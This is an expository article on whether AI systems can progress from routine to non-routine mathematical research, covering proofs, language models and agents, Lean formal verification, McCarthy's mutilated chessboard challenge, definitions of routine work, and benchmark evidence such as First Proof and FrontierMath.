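# Will AI move from routine to non-routine mathematical research? The argument and the disagreement among mathematicians

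## What mathematical research involves and how AI systems take part

Mathematicians add to their subject mostly by proving statements that nobody has proved before, and artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now write some of those proofs. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their unpublished work but withheld the proofs. Systems from the AI companies OpenAI and Google DeepMind each answered about half. Most of the questions came from lemmas, which are intermediate statements on the way to a larger result (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof*).

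An AI system that correctly proves such a lemma for a specialist within a day may still be unable to write her paper. The paper also required someone to choose the problem, guess what was true, and see that this lemma was the step that mattered. Mathematicians disagree about whether AI systems will be able to do the rest of her job, and how soon.

### What a mathematician does

A small example introduces most of the vocabulary. Adding up the odd numbers in order gives 1, then 1 + 3 = 4, then 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, then 16, and these totals look like the square numbers. Someone who writes down "the sum of the first *n* odd numbers is *n*²", and believes it without being able to show it, has made a *conjecture*. A *proof* is an argument that covers every case, however large *n* is. The proof here uses a *lemma*, a smaller result that helps prove a larger one. The lemma is that the square after *n*²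 is larger by 2*n* + 1, since (*n* + 1)² = *n*² + 2*n* + 1. The first total is 1, which is 1², and whenever the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², the next odd number is 2*n* + 1, so adding it gives the next square. Once proved, the conjecture is a *theorem*.

Conjectures also fail. The formula *n*² + *n* + 41 gives a prime number (a number above 1 that only 1 and itself divide) for every whole number *n* from 0 to 39, which might suggest that it always does. At *n* = 40, however, it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. This is a *counterexample*, a single case that disproves a claim about all *n*.

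The odd-number example leaves out the first step of research, which is choosing a question. A mathematician could also ask how often the digit 7 appears among the odd numbers, but hardly anyone would care about the answer, because little else in mathematics depends on it. Choosing a question means judging in advance how much its answer will matter to other mathematics. The next step is guessing, such as going from 1, 4, 9, 16 to *n*². *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes research as a loop of discovery, proof and refutation. In practice, a failed proof often suggests a better guess.

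Finding a lemma is a different task from proving it. Anyone who knows school algebra can prove that the squares of *n* and *n* + 1 differ by 2*n* + 1, once they are given the statement. It is harder to see that the difference between squares is worth examining, and in research this step can be most of the work. Abouzaid and colleagues say it took significant effort to identify the lemmas they used as the crucial steps in the larger papers.

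Mathematicians also make definitions. They choose, for example, to exclude 1 from the prime numbers. If 1 counted as prime, 6 could be written as both 2 × 3 and 1 × 2 × 3, and the theorem that every whole number above 1 breaks into primes in only one way would be false as stated. Abouzaid and colleagues give a larger example, Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, which is a statement about three-dimensional shapes. The proof became possible only after William Thurston found a new way of thinking about geometric objects and Richard Hamilton invented a new kind of dynamics for how they change.

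Then somebody has to write up the result. The odd-number theorem has a second proof, which uses a picture. Adding an L-shaped border of 2*n* + 1 dots along two sides of an *n* by *n* square of dots makes a square with *n* + 1 dots on each side. Both proofs are correct, but a reader who has seen the picture tends to remember why the theorem holds.

The last stage is refereeing, in which other specialists read the work before a journal accepts it. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a second round of First Proof, in June 2026, that copied this procedure. Two or three experts read each AI-written solution without knowing which system had produced it. They gave most weight to correctness, commented on new ideas and citations, and chose one of four grades: essentially flawless, minor revisions (a few errors that are easy to correct), major revisions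 (a flaw that would take significant work to repair), or reject.

Both rounds are among the most careful measurements, but they tested only proving, the part of research that is easiest to measure. The organisers said in June that they had no concrete proposal for testing whether AI systems can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions, which they consider at least as important as proofs.

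### Language models, scaffolds and agents

Nearly all the systems behind the recent results run on a *language model*, a program that predicts text. Williamson (2026), in *AI and humanity's long conversation*, notes for a public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, explains the idea for mathematicians. The program cuts text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. At first the probabilities are close to uniform. Training then runs the model over enormous amounts of text and adjusts its internal numbers, a little at a time, to bring down a quantity called the *loss*:

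−Σ log *p*(*tᵢ* | *t*₁ … *tᵢ*₋₁)

Here *p* is the probability that the model gave to token *tᵢ*, given the tokens before it. The sum is large when the model gave low probability to the tokens that came next. *Post-training* then turns this predictor into a model that answers questions and writes, in Williamson's words, "mathematics that is sometimes correct".

Williamson argues that a system that predicts text very well must have some sort of understanding. His example is a page from a graduate textbook on algebraic geometry, where he hides one symbol in the middle of a proof. A mathematician can guess from the paragraph alone that the symbol names a point, and someone who knows some geometry and has read the previous page can be almost certain which point. The example shows that following the argument improves predictions, but only tests can show how far any particular model can follow it.

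A *reasoning model* is a language model trained further to write out its working at length before it answers, so that it can try an approach, run into a contradiction and start again. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were early examples. Writing out the working takes computation, so one way to apply more computation to a hard problem is to let the model write for longer.

Another way is to put software around the model. A *scaffold*, which many researchers call a *harness*, runs a model many times, checks its attempts and feeds the results back. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) defines an *agent* as a model plus a harness. Liu, a mathematician at Stanford, works on several agents. In Rethlas, one of the simpler ones, a generator writes a proof, a verifier looks for mistakes, and the cycle repeats. In Danus, a group of agents works on the same problem. Liu compares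 it to a research group of junior students with an administrator and an outside expert. The agents share a graph of facts the system has verified, so they can build on each other's results.

Rethlas took 44 minutes on a question about algebraic groups and five hours on one in combinatorics, and Danus took about five days on another. A bare model had failed on all three. On the algebraic groups question, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro gave a wrong proof, while Rethlas, running on GPT-5.5, gave a correct one. One of the systems' own builders selected these cases, so they show that a scaffold can help but not how often it does. But the First Proof organisers, who built none of the systems they tested, also found that academic teams can get better mathematics out of a model this way, at a substantial financial cost. Whether a model can prove something therefore depends on how long it runs, how many copies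 run in parallel, the budget and whether anybody helps. A result is *autonomous* if no person supplied a mathematical idea or hint along the way.

Some systems search for mathematical objects instead of writing proofs. Williamson and four co-authors wanted to know how large a hypercube (the many-dimensional version of a cube) fits inside a certain network. The points of the network are all the orderings of *n* things, and a line joins two orderings if a single swap turns one into the other. They used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes variations on short computer programs and a scoring program keeps the good ones. They set the score to be the average size of the hypercube for *n* from 10 to 50. Overnight, AlphaEvolve found a program that did much better than anything before it, but nobody knew why it worked. They then spent several days "decompiling" it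 into mathematics that a person could follow, and the result was a hypercube whose dimension grows like *n* log *n*, which is within a constant factor of the best possible.

AI systems also have some part in most of the other work. In *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures by Encoding How Theorems Build* (2026), researchers gave an agent one published paper and told it to work alone until it had written a conjecture, with at most 300 words for the statement and 1,500 for the argument in its favour. OSVerify is a refereeing system in which one agent proposes errors in a proof and another checks whether they are real. Liu reports that it found an error in a number theory manuscript after 12 rounds with leading general models had found none. Day to day, mathematicians use AI for more modest tasks, such as searching the literature, writing code and looking for small mistakes. *What Remains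 Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) adds generating examples, suggesting intermediate lemmas and getting oriented in an unfamiliar area.

Avigad (2026), in *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?*, argues that AI for mathematics includes proof assistants, solvers for logical constraints and neural networks that detect patterns in mathematical data, as well as language models. He argues that the race to settle famous conjectures is crowding out these other tools, though he concedes that none of them has been nearly as successful as language models.

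### Prose proofs and formal proofs

Mathematicians normally write proofs in prose, for readers who can fill in the small steps. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a mathematician need only write them as 2*a* and 2*b* and note that their sum is 2(*a* + *b*). Research proofs leave out far more, and a step that both author and referee took for granted can contain an error. Some proofs are also too big for referees to check fully. The Indian Express gives the example of Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. The proof ran to hundreds of pages plus extensive computer calculations, and after years of review the referees could not certify all of it.

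A *formal proof* spells out every step in a language that a computer can check. The language that matters most here is Lean, which comes with a shared library of definitions and theorems called Mathlib. In Lean the theorem about even numbers can look like this:

`theorem even_sum (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) : Even (a + b) := ha.add hb`

The text before `:=` is the statement that if *a* and *b* are natural numbers and both are even, then *a* + *b* is even. The proof comes after `:=`, and in this case it only cites a fact in Mathlib.

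A small program called the *kernel* checks each proof and does nothing else. Human and AI authors usually write proofs using automated shortcuts called *tactics*, but every tactic has to produce a full proof for the kernel to check. A bug in a tactic therefore can't make a false theorem pass, as Lean's developers point out in their manual. Unlike a language model, the kernel applies fixed logical rules and makes no statistical guesses. It could still have bugs, however. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes the usual precaution of running the proof through several versions of the kernel in different programming languages, because the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them.

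A tick in the Lean editor doesn't guarantee that a proof is complete. Lean lets authors write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and a theorem that relies on someone else's unfinished proof can still show as checked. A command that lists a theorem's axioms, the assumptions it ultimately depends on, reveals such gaps. Three standard axioms are harmless, and any others need explaining. The manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately misleading ones, and Lean's developers recommend checking both more strictly with a tool called comparator. A person writes the statement in a separate, trusted file. Comparator then builds the proof in isolation, replays it through Lean's kernel and confirms that it proves the statement in that file. Users still have to trust Lean's logic, the kernel's code, comparator and its isolation, and the person who wrote the statement.

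No program can take over that last job, because the statement's intended meaning is found in textbooks and in people's heads. For example, the natural numbers have no negatives, so Lean's designers had to decide what 2 − 3 should be, and they made it 0. One can therefore prove in Lean that two different natural numbers can have a difference of 0. The proof is valid, but the minus sign doesn't mean what a reader would expect. A research statement may depend on dozens of definitions, and any of them could have a similar mismatch. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi, told The Indian Express, "A Lean proof is not the final stamp of semantic correctness."

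OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026 raised doubts of this sort. Liu describes a dispute over whether the formal statement captured the informal one, while The Indian Express reports on a preprint arguing that the formal proof did not match the argument in OpenAI's paper. If the formal statement is wrong, the computer has verified a different theorem. If only the arguments differ, the theorem stands, but the computer has not checked the paper's argument. The formal statement is less likely to be wrong when the community wrote it before the proof appeared. Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis when a proof arrived in November, and two independent tools confirmed that the statements matched, as International Business Times reported in *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

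A correct proof of the right statement may not be new. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) separates the question of whether a result is new from whether a checker accepts its proof. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro solved several of the many problems that Paul Erdős left, and another AI system, Aristotle, translated the proofs into Lean. One of the problems, number 397, turned out to have appeared in a Chinese selection test for the 2012 Mathematical Olympiad.

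Formal proofs were rare until recently because writing them took so much labour. The formal version of Hales's proof took about 20 work-years and runs to some 500,000 lines. AI systems now do much of the translation from prose into code, called *autoformalisation*. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic said that its model Claude had formalised a known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines of code.

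### Dates

AlphaEvolve appeared in 2025, and AI systems achieved gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad that July. Not all the results announced in 2026 have been independently checked. They are listed here by date of announcement, mostly from Liu with one addition from Williamson: Erdős problems in January; First Proof and Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia in February; unit distances in May; the cycle double cover conjecture and the Jacobian conjecture in July; OpenAI's ten advances, the Hadamard matrix of order 668 and the six-sphere in August; the forced Navier–Stokes equations in September; OpenAI's 722 manuscripts in October; and the Riemann hypothesis and the unforced Navier–Stokes equations on 20 November. In early December, the Clay Mathematics Institute had not yet decided on its million-dollar prize for the Riemann hypothesis.

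## What makes a piece of mathematics routine or non-routine

In *How to Solve It*, a 1945 handbook for students and their teachers, George Pólya calls a problem routine if a student can solve it by putting particular values into a general problem that has already been solved, or by following a well-worn example step by step, "without any trace of originality". Such a problem takes care and patience but no judgement. His example is the equation *x*² − 3*x* + 2 = 0, which is routine for a class that has just learned the general formula for quadratics. The students substitute −3 and 2 for two letters in the formula and get the answers 1 and 2. Pólya also calls the equation routine for a class that has not seen the formula but has just solved half a dozen similar equations. For students who have never met a quadratic, the same equation is a real problem.

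In February 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt used the phrase "involved but routine for experts", which extends this idea to research. Unlike a school exercise, such work can run to many pages and contain errors on any of them. But a specialist in the right area would know from the start which methods to use, and would expect them to work.

Litt's phrase leaves open what makes such work routine. It could be that known methods are enough, that the right expert would finish in a predictable time, or that the work gives other mathematicians nothing new to use. These usually go together, but in a puzzle about dominoes some hold and others don't.

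### The mutilated chessboard

Removing two diagonally opposite corner squares from a chessboard leaves 62 squares. A domino covers two squares that share an edge. Can 31 dominoes cover the 62 squares without overlapping or sticking out over the edge?

One way to find out is to try, and a 4 by 4 board with the same two corners missing is small enough to finish by hand. If (1,2) means the square in row 1, column 2, the missing squares are (1,1) and (4,4). The domino covering (1,2) must also cover (2,2) or (1,3). If it covers (2,2), then (2,1) can only pair with (3,1), (4,1) with (4,2), and (4,3) with (3,3), which leaves (3,2) with no free neighbour. If it covers (1,3), there is again only one choice at each step: (1,4) with (2,4), (3,4) with (3,3), (2,3) with (2,2), (4,3) with (4,2), and (3,2) with (3,1). That leaves (2,1) and (4,1), which do not touch. Both cases fail, so no covering exists.

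The search is routine in Pólya's sense because it only requires following these instructions. The same instructions work on the full board, but with far more branches. (An uncut 8 by 8 board has 12,988,816 coverings.) Hardly anyone would finish the search by hand, and solving the 8 by 8 board would not settle the 10 by 10 case.

The usual proof takes a few lines. The squares of a chessboard alternate in colour, so a domino always covers one black square and one white square. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, whereas 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each. The argument works for every board with an even side *n*, where the counts are *n*²/2 and *n*²/2 − 2. If the side is odd, an odd number of squares remains, so dominoes cannot cover them all.

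The new idea is to use colour. The question would be the same on a plain grid. Once a solver has the idea, though, similar puzzles become routine. The same count rules out a covering whenever the two missing squares are the same colour.

Other puzzles look just as similar but are less routine. One asks whether tiles that each cover four squares in a row can cover a whole 10 by 10 board. Two colours don't help, but four colours in diagonal stripes show that it can't be done. Each tile covers one square of each colour, so the 25 tiles would need 25 squares of each, and the board has 26, 25, 25 and 24. Someone who knows the chessboard proof still has to come up with the small new idea of using four colours.

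If we instead remove one black square and one white square from the chessboard, equal numbers of each colour remain, so counting colours doesn't show whether dominoes can cover the rest. The mathematician Ralph Gomory settled this version with a different idea, drawing a closed path that visits every square once. Colours alternate along the path, so removing one square of each colour leaves stretches of even length, and dominoes laid end to end along them cover the remaining squares.

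### A test for automated provers

The puzzle was already well known when John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", set it as a challenge to programmers. McCarthy (1964), in *A Tough nut for Proof Procedures*, conjectured that it would be very difficult for programs to solve. He wrote the puzzle out in *first-order logic*, a formal language for statements about individual objects. Each square is either bare or joined by a domino to the neighbour on one of its four sides. Fifteen sentences describe the board and the dominoes, and McCarthy asked for a program that could prove that they contradict each other. He could not see how to turn the usual proof into steps that programs of the day could carry out.

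McCarthy (1999) explained the obstacle more fully 35 years later, in *Creative Solutions to Problems*. He pointed out that those sentences cannot express the colour of a square, or how many squares have a given property. A program that stayed within that language could not state the short proof, let alone find it.

McCarthy used the puzzle to define a creative solution as one that involves concepts found neither in the statement of the problem nor in the general knowledge around it. The definition applies to the solution, not the solver, so it avoids the question of whether a machine can be creative. He also separated the creative part of a proof from the rest. For the chessboard, he gave the idea in one sentence, that a domino covers two squares of opposite color, which is enough for some people to work out the rest.

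His lectures started an informal competition for the *least* creative proof. Shmuel Winograd of IBM offered one without colours. The top row has seven squares left. Dominoes lying along the row cover an even number of them, so an odd number of dominoes must stick down into the second row. Those fill an odd number of its eight squares and leave an odd number, so an odd number of dominoes must stick down into the third row, and so on. The eight rows have seven boundaries between them, and seven odd numbers add up to an odd number, so the number of vertical dominoes is odd. The same argument on the columns makes the number of horizontal dominoes odd. The total must therefore be even, but covering the 62 squares takes 31 dominoes. Winograd got the idea from a film about teaching, in which a pupil starts a similar argument and the teacher interrupts to lead him to the standard proof, and he wondered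 whether the pupil's idea would have worked.

Marvin Minsky of MIT counted along diagonals instead. The diagonal next to one missing corner has two squares, and both must pair with squares in the next diagonal, which has three. That leaves one square there, which must pair with a square in the diagonal of four. By the same subtraction, three dominoes cross to the diagonal of five, two to the diagonal of six, four to the diagonal of seven, and three to the long diagonal of eight. Dominoes from the opposite corner cover another three squares of the long diagonal, so two stay bare. McCarthy reports that a veterinarian could complete this proof after hearing only where to start and what to count.

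McCarthy decided that both proofs were creative after all. He kept the term "genuinely non-creative" for the work of two computer programs, by Mark Stickel and Dan Pehoushek, which solved the 8 by 8 puzzle by search, without any new idea. They used 256 yes-or-no variables, one for each of the four directions a domino might point from each square, and searched for values that fit the rules. McCarthy reports that Stickel's program took 80.3 seconds in 1983 and 5.3 seconds on a 1990s personal computer.

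Larger boards were harder. Programs of this type, called *SAT solvers*, look for values that make a formula true or prove that none exist. Many of them rely on resolution, a rule that combines two conditions into a third. *Generating Extended Resolution Proofs with a BDD-Based SAT Solver* (2021) notes that any resolution proof for the mutilated chessboard must be exponentially long, so even a faster computer soon fails as the board grows.

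A solver can escape this limit if its proofs can use new variables. *Apply All, Prove Once* (Bryant, Battleman and Heule, 2026) describes a widely used proof format that lets a proof define variables absent from the original formula. Such a variable is about the closest equivalent here to McCarthy's new concept. The format does not specify which variables to define, and people have often supplied the plan. The 2021 solver used new variables, and its designers also had it scan the board one column at a time, which greatly improved its performance.

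Automated methods have trouble discovering the colouring idea, so *Clausal Proofs of Mutilated Chessboards* (2019) offers a different short argument that is much easier for a computer to find. The argument rules out some patterns of dominoes because other patterns can replace them. For instance, two dominoes side by side fill the same 2 by 2 square whether they are horizontal or vertical, so a proof need consider only one of the two positions. The researchers recognised the idea while studying proofs that one of their own programs had found.

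The puzzle was still a useful test in September 2026. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) compares solvers specialised for single families of problems. The baseline solver solved two of five chessboard problems, and a specialised solver that worked across the board along diagonals solved three. Another wrote its proofs in a format that allows arguments like the one from 2019 but solved only one, so a program can fail to find a short proof even when its format allows one. A solver using VeriPB, a format that allows counting because its proofs can add up inequalities, solved all five, with a speed-up of about 13,000 times even including the time to check the proofs. This fits McCarthy's diagnosis, since much of the difficulty disappeared once the proof language let the program count.

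### Known methods, a predictable time, or something new

If mathematics counts as routine whenever known methods are enough for it, the definition also has to limit the effort allowed. Without that limit, the puzzle on the 8 by 8 board was routine before anyone thought of colours, because trying every placement is a known method and is enough to solve it. Every provable statement would also be routine, because a computer can list all possible formal proofs in order of length until it reaches a proof of that statement. In practice the search would almost never finish. Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, start from the theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every statement, whether it has a proof. They argue that settling open questions will stay difficult for computers for essentially the same reason that it is difficult for people.

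A definition that specifies a person and a time supplies that limit. Work is routine if the right expert, shown the statement, could estimate how long the proof would take and then write it in about that time. Somebody can test this by asking the expert before any proof exists. The weakness is the choice of expert. For the chessboard, the right expert is someone who has seen a colouring argument, and she needs a minute. If one may choose the expert after seeing the proof, almost every result becomes routine for someone, including the person who discovered it.

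Mathematics can also be classed as routine or non-routine by what it produces beyond the answer. On this definition, colouring is non-routine because it also solves other puzzles, while Stickel's search is routine because it produced only the answer. Tao (2026) gives some support for this definition in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*. He lists developing new theories, structures and techniques as a goal of mathematics alongside solving problems. He argues that progress on one usually brought progress on the other in the past, so mathematicians could use solved problems as a rough measure of everything else they valued. He expects AI to weaken that link.

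But the product takes a long time to judge. In Tao's account, the last and slowest stage comes when mathematicians restate a result in its natural form, connect it to related results and absorb it into the standard toolkit. A definition that depends on the product therefore can't classify a proof announced last month. It also misclassifies a brilliant idea that works only once. Minsky's diagonal count is close to being such an idea. McCarthy gave it high marks for non-creativity because it is specific to the 8 by 8 board, but he thought it contained an idea.

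### Hard, long, open, surprising, autonomous

Under all three definitions, being non-routine differs from several other qualities people praise in a result. Difficulty is the easiest of these to confuse with it, and McCarthy warns against doing so, although he grants that the two usually go together. The colouring proof is non-routine for someone who has never seen one, but a child can follow it. Almost nobody could search the full board by hand, though doing so needs no ideas.

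The length of a proof is also a poor guide to whether it is routine. The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem is whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. The answer is no, because a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. A SAT solver built the proof automatically, and it takes up 200 terabytes (Heule and Kullmann, *The Science of Brute Force*). In *Everything's Bigger in Texas*, Heule writes that the enormous size is not important and that a shorter proof would have been better.

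The triples problem had also been open for a long time, and a search settled it. Famous open problems are a small and unusual selection of all open problems. Dean and Naibo observe that mathematical language can express infinitely many statements, so there will always be infinitely many that nobody has proved or refuted. Probably no one has worked out whether the digits of 7 multiplied by itself 123,456,789 times add up to an even number. That question is literally open, but a computer could answer it with ordinary arithmetic.

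In 1996 a theorem-proving program settled the Robbins problem, which asked whether a short list of equations from the 1930s is enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Gina Kolata wrote in The New York Times that the proof "would have been called creative if a human had thought of it". Dean and Naibo classify the program's method as brute-force search, in which a program generates candidates and tests them. Both descriptions can be right, because Kolata was describing how the proof would strike a mathematician, not how the program found it. A proof that surprises mathematicians is therefore weak evidence that the program used a new method.

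Whether a result is autonomous is also a separate matter, and depends on who supplied the ideas. Once people had put the triples problem in a form the solver could use, it built its proof by search, without help. Minsky's proof contains an idea, but the share done by McCarthy's veterinarian was routine because the instructions already included that idea. An AI system is in the veterinarian's position if it finishes a proof after a mathematician's hint, but not if it supplies the hint itself.

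### Who is asked, and when

Pólya also gives an example of a problem that is hard for one reader and obvious to another. The task is to use each of the digits 0 to 9 exactly once to write numbers that add up to 100. One can come close, since 19 + 28 + 30 + 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 = 99, but 100 is impossible, and Pólya says that quite good students may be unable to prove this. The ten digits add up to 45, so if the digits in the tens places add up to *t*, the rest add up to 45 − *t*. The total is then 10*t* + 45 − *t*, or 9(*t* + 5), which is always a multiple of 9, and 100 is not. A reader who knows "casting out nines", an old method for checking sums, can see the whole argument immediately.

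McCarthy similarly found that, even within one proof, whether a hint contains the whole idea depends on the ability of the person who receives it. Once somebody has noticed that an odd number of dominoes stick down from the top row, a good mathematician can complete Winograd's argument, but other people may get stuck partway.

Whether a piece of mathematics is routine also depends on when it is done. Archimedes had to invent an argument to find the area under a parabola, and students now do it as homework. Mathematics continually becomes routine through the process Tao describes, in which results gradually join the standard toolkit. After reading a clear proof, a specialist may wrongly think that she would have found it. Tao adds that polished writing can make routine and difficult steps look equally easy. In a paper by a person, an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark often marks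 where the author struggled, and text that an AI system has smoothed over may have lost those marks. An expert's opinion of how routine a problem is is more reliable if she gives it before she sees a solution.

Language models further complicate the idea of the right specialist, because a problem may be routine for a model trained on nearly everything written without being routine for any one person. Suppose a question in combinatorics follows quickly from a theorem that every algebraic geometer knows. If the combinatorialist does not know the theorem and the geometer has never heard of the question, neither would call it routine, but the proof could be a short step for a model trained on the literature of both fields. Mathematicians disagree about how many of the recent results are such *shallow generalisations*, small steps from known material that very wide knowledge makes possible.

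Training on a wide range of text also makes old problems poor tests of invention. The chessboard problem was a fair test of whether Stickel's program needed a new idea, because the program had not been given published puzzle solutions. The colouring proof very likely appears many times in a language model's training data, so a model that produces it shows evidence of memory and little evidence of invention.

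From here on, *routine for experts* means work that a specialist in the right area could do with known techniques, even if it is long or intricate. *Non-routine* means work that needs something the right specialist doesn't already have, such as a new technique, connection, definition or question. Both definitions refer to human specialists and what they knew before the result appeared. An advance estimate of how long the work will take is evidence that it is routine, and later use of its method by other mathematicians is evidence that it was non-routine.

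The imagined question in combinatorics is non-routine by this definition, because no single specialist knew both halves of the answer. An AI system could therefore do non-routine mathematics through breadth of knowledge alone, without inventing a technique. Someone who thinks this should not count can replace the single specialist in the definition with two who talk to each other, which makes the same proof routine. The original definition does not determine which comparison is fairer, and it is seldom clear how many people a problem would have needed.

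The definition also doesn't measure how non-routine a piece of mathematics is. Going from two colours to four on a 10 by 10 board takes something new if the solver has only seen two. Hamilton's work towards the Poincaré conjecture also took something new. Both are non-routine, but a system that can manage the colouring step may be far from capable of Hamilton's theory building.

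## The argument from the pace of improvement

Two mathematicians who disagree about whether AI will do research may be arguing about different claims. One may mean that a model will sometimes prove a lemma for a hundred dollars, and the other that a model will found a new branch of geometry on its own. Tao separates such claims with a template he calls the AI Capability Conjecture: some AI tools will soon manage some research-level tasks in some fields of mathematics, at some cost, with some human supervision, some success rate and some level of quality. The conjecture changes depending on how each "some" is specified.

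Tao distinguishes only roughly between weak and strong versions. The table fills in the blanks once each way.

| Blank | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Date | by the end of 2026 | by 2030 |
| Tool | at least one specialised system | ordinary commercial models |
| Cost | a few hundred dollars per lemma | no more than paying a mathematician for the same work |
| Supervision | a specialist states the problem and checks the proof | none |
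| Task | proving a lemma | choosing a question, developing the ideas and writing the paper |
| Field | a few | all of pure mathematics |
| Success rate | one problem in ten | as often as a leading mathematician |
| Quality | correct after minor revisions | as good as the best papers of the year |

The weak version is already true, because four systems together earned passing grades on seven of the ten problems in First Proof's June round. The strong version is a *short timeline*, a forecast that AI will match the best human research mathematics by about 2030. In 2025, Litt bet against a similar forecast.

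Tao writes that mathematicians could carry on much as before if even the weak versions were false, but will find that very hard if the strongest are true. He asks his readers to suppose that a fairly strong version holds, whether or not they believe it or want it, and then asks what mathematicians value. He does not argue for any version, so the argument that today's weak version will soon become a strong one needs separate support.

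### Four premises

That argument, called the *trajectory argument* from here on, can be written as four premises:

1. The measured mathematical ability of AI systems has risen fast.
2. It will keep rising.
3. No barrier separates work that is routine for experts from non-routine work.
4. Whatever people still supply can itself be automated.

If all four premises hold, AI systems will eventually do non-routine mathematics autonomously, and if the pace of improvement also continues, they will do so within a few years. Someone who accepts only the first two premises could expect AI to do no more than prove longer and harder lemmas. The third premise extends the trend to non-routine work, and the fourth is that AI can do this work without a mathematician's help.

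Litt argued for the last two in February 2026. He reasoned that any insurmountable obstacles would already have blocked abilities that the systems plainly have. The human help a system needs may be as little as a one-sentence hint or a few hours of prodding, and he saw no reason why software could not provide that too.

### How fast measured ability has risen

In July 2025 experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. First Proof followed seven months later. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) compares the Olympiad to starting an ambitious college course in mathematics and First Proof to finishing graduate school, a progression that takes a person most of a decade.

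The comparison makes the two tests look more alike than they are. Just after the Olympiad, Litt pointed out that contestants spend an average of 1.5 hours on each problem, while good research takes months or years (quoted in Willison 2025). *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, a mathematician's article in Scientific American, also raises doubts about reliability. It describes a model that applied a fact about ordinary categories (a kind of algebraic structure) to more general ones, where specialists know it is false. The mathematician would never trust a language model's proof without being able to verify it, and recommends proof assistants for checking it.

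FrontierMath is a more useful measurement because it used the same kind of problem for over a year. Epoch AI, a research organisation, built it from hard problems whose answers a program can check. Tier 4, the hardest group, opened in July 2025 with 50 problems, and the best model at the time scored about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. QbitAI reported that month, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, that Astra then solved the only problem in the tier that no AI had yet solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

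The two scores are for different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch published *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and left 43 problems in Tier 4. Correct answers can be marked wrong when the answer key has errors, so the 2025 score may have been too low. But errors can't explain most of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty and the best model of 2025 had really solved all of them, it would still have scored under 50%.

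One better reason for caution is that OpenAI paid for the original benchmark and had access to nearly all its questions, and the top score belongs to an OpenAI model. Another is that somebody already knew the answer to every problem in the tier. A perfect score shows that a model can solve very hard problems of a kind that mathematicians can set and mark, but not how well it would do on a problem that nobody has solved.

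For open problems the record is longer but harder to interpret. Tao warns that most of the public evidence comes from uncontrolled conditions, and that people announce successes but not failures. Companies often don't report how many attempts they made, how much computation they used, how much people helped, or whether the literature already contained something close to the answer. He adds that people sometimes confuse whether a claim about AI is true with whether they would like it to be.

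Unreported failures can make a model appear to improve when it hasn't. Suppose a company tries its model on 1,000 open problems, solves 10 and announces them. A year later it tries 10,000, solves 100 and announces those. Announcements have risen tenfold, but only because the company made more attempts. The success rate is 1% in both years, and if the second batch of problems was easier, the model may have got worse. Ruling this out requires the number of attempts, which benchmarks such as Tier 4 and First Proof provide but press releases usually don't.

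This objection doesn't rule out all of the evidence. One correct proof of a hard theorem shows that a system can prove such a theorem at least once, at some cost, no matter how many other problems it failed on. A list of successes can establish a version of Tao's conjecture in which the success rate is tiny and the cost enormous, but not the versions that would put mathematicians out of work.

So measured ability has risen fast, and the Tier 4 results alone show this for problems with checkable answers. It is much less certain how fast the success rate on open problems has risen.

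### Why expect the rise to continue

Williamson thinks the most rational hypothesis is that AI systems will keep improving. Several mathematicians have told him that they expect the big AI companies to lose interest in mathematics soon and the subject to return to something like normal, which he calls wishful thinking.

Williamson argues that nobody has a good theory of why the models work as well as they do, so nobody has a good way to predict what they will be unable to do next year. He considers the best guide to be how their performance has changed on tasks that resemble mathematics. He counts himself among the many who predicted, as recently as two years ago, that a language model would not give a mathematician useful answers. In early May 2026 he was still preparing slides to persuade colleagues that the models could sometimes help with research. By the time he gave the lecture in July,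 those colleagues were absorbing AI results on major open problems.

There is one regularity that engineers can rely on, although it concerns the loss and not mathematics. For a model with *N* adjustable numbers, trained on *D* tokens of text, experiments fit a formula of this shape:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *L*∞ + *A N*^(−α) + *B D*^(−β)

*L*∞ is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable, and the other letters are constants found by experiment. The formula is called a *scaling law*. If α were 0.3, for example, a model with ten times as many adjustable numbers would have a second term about half as large, since 10^(−0.3) is about 0.5. More resources therefore lower the loss quite predictably, but each further halving of that term would take another tenfold increase in adjustable numbers. Williamson notes that the relationship between a model's loss and which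 questions it can answer remains subtle.

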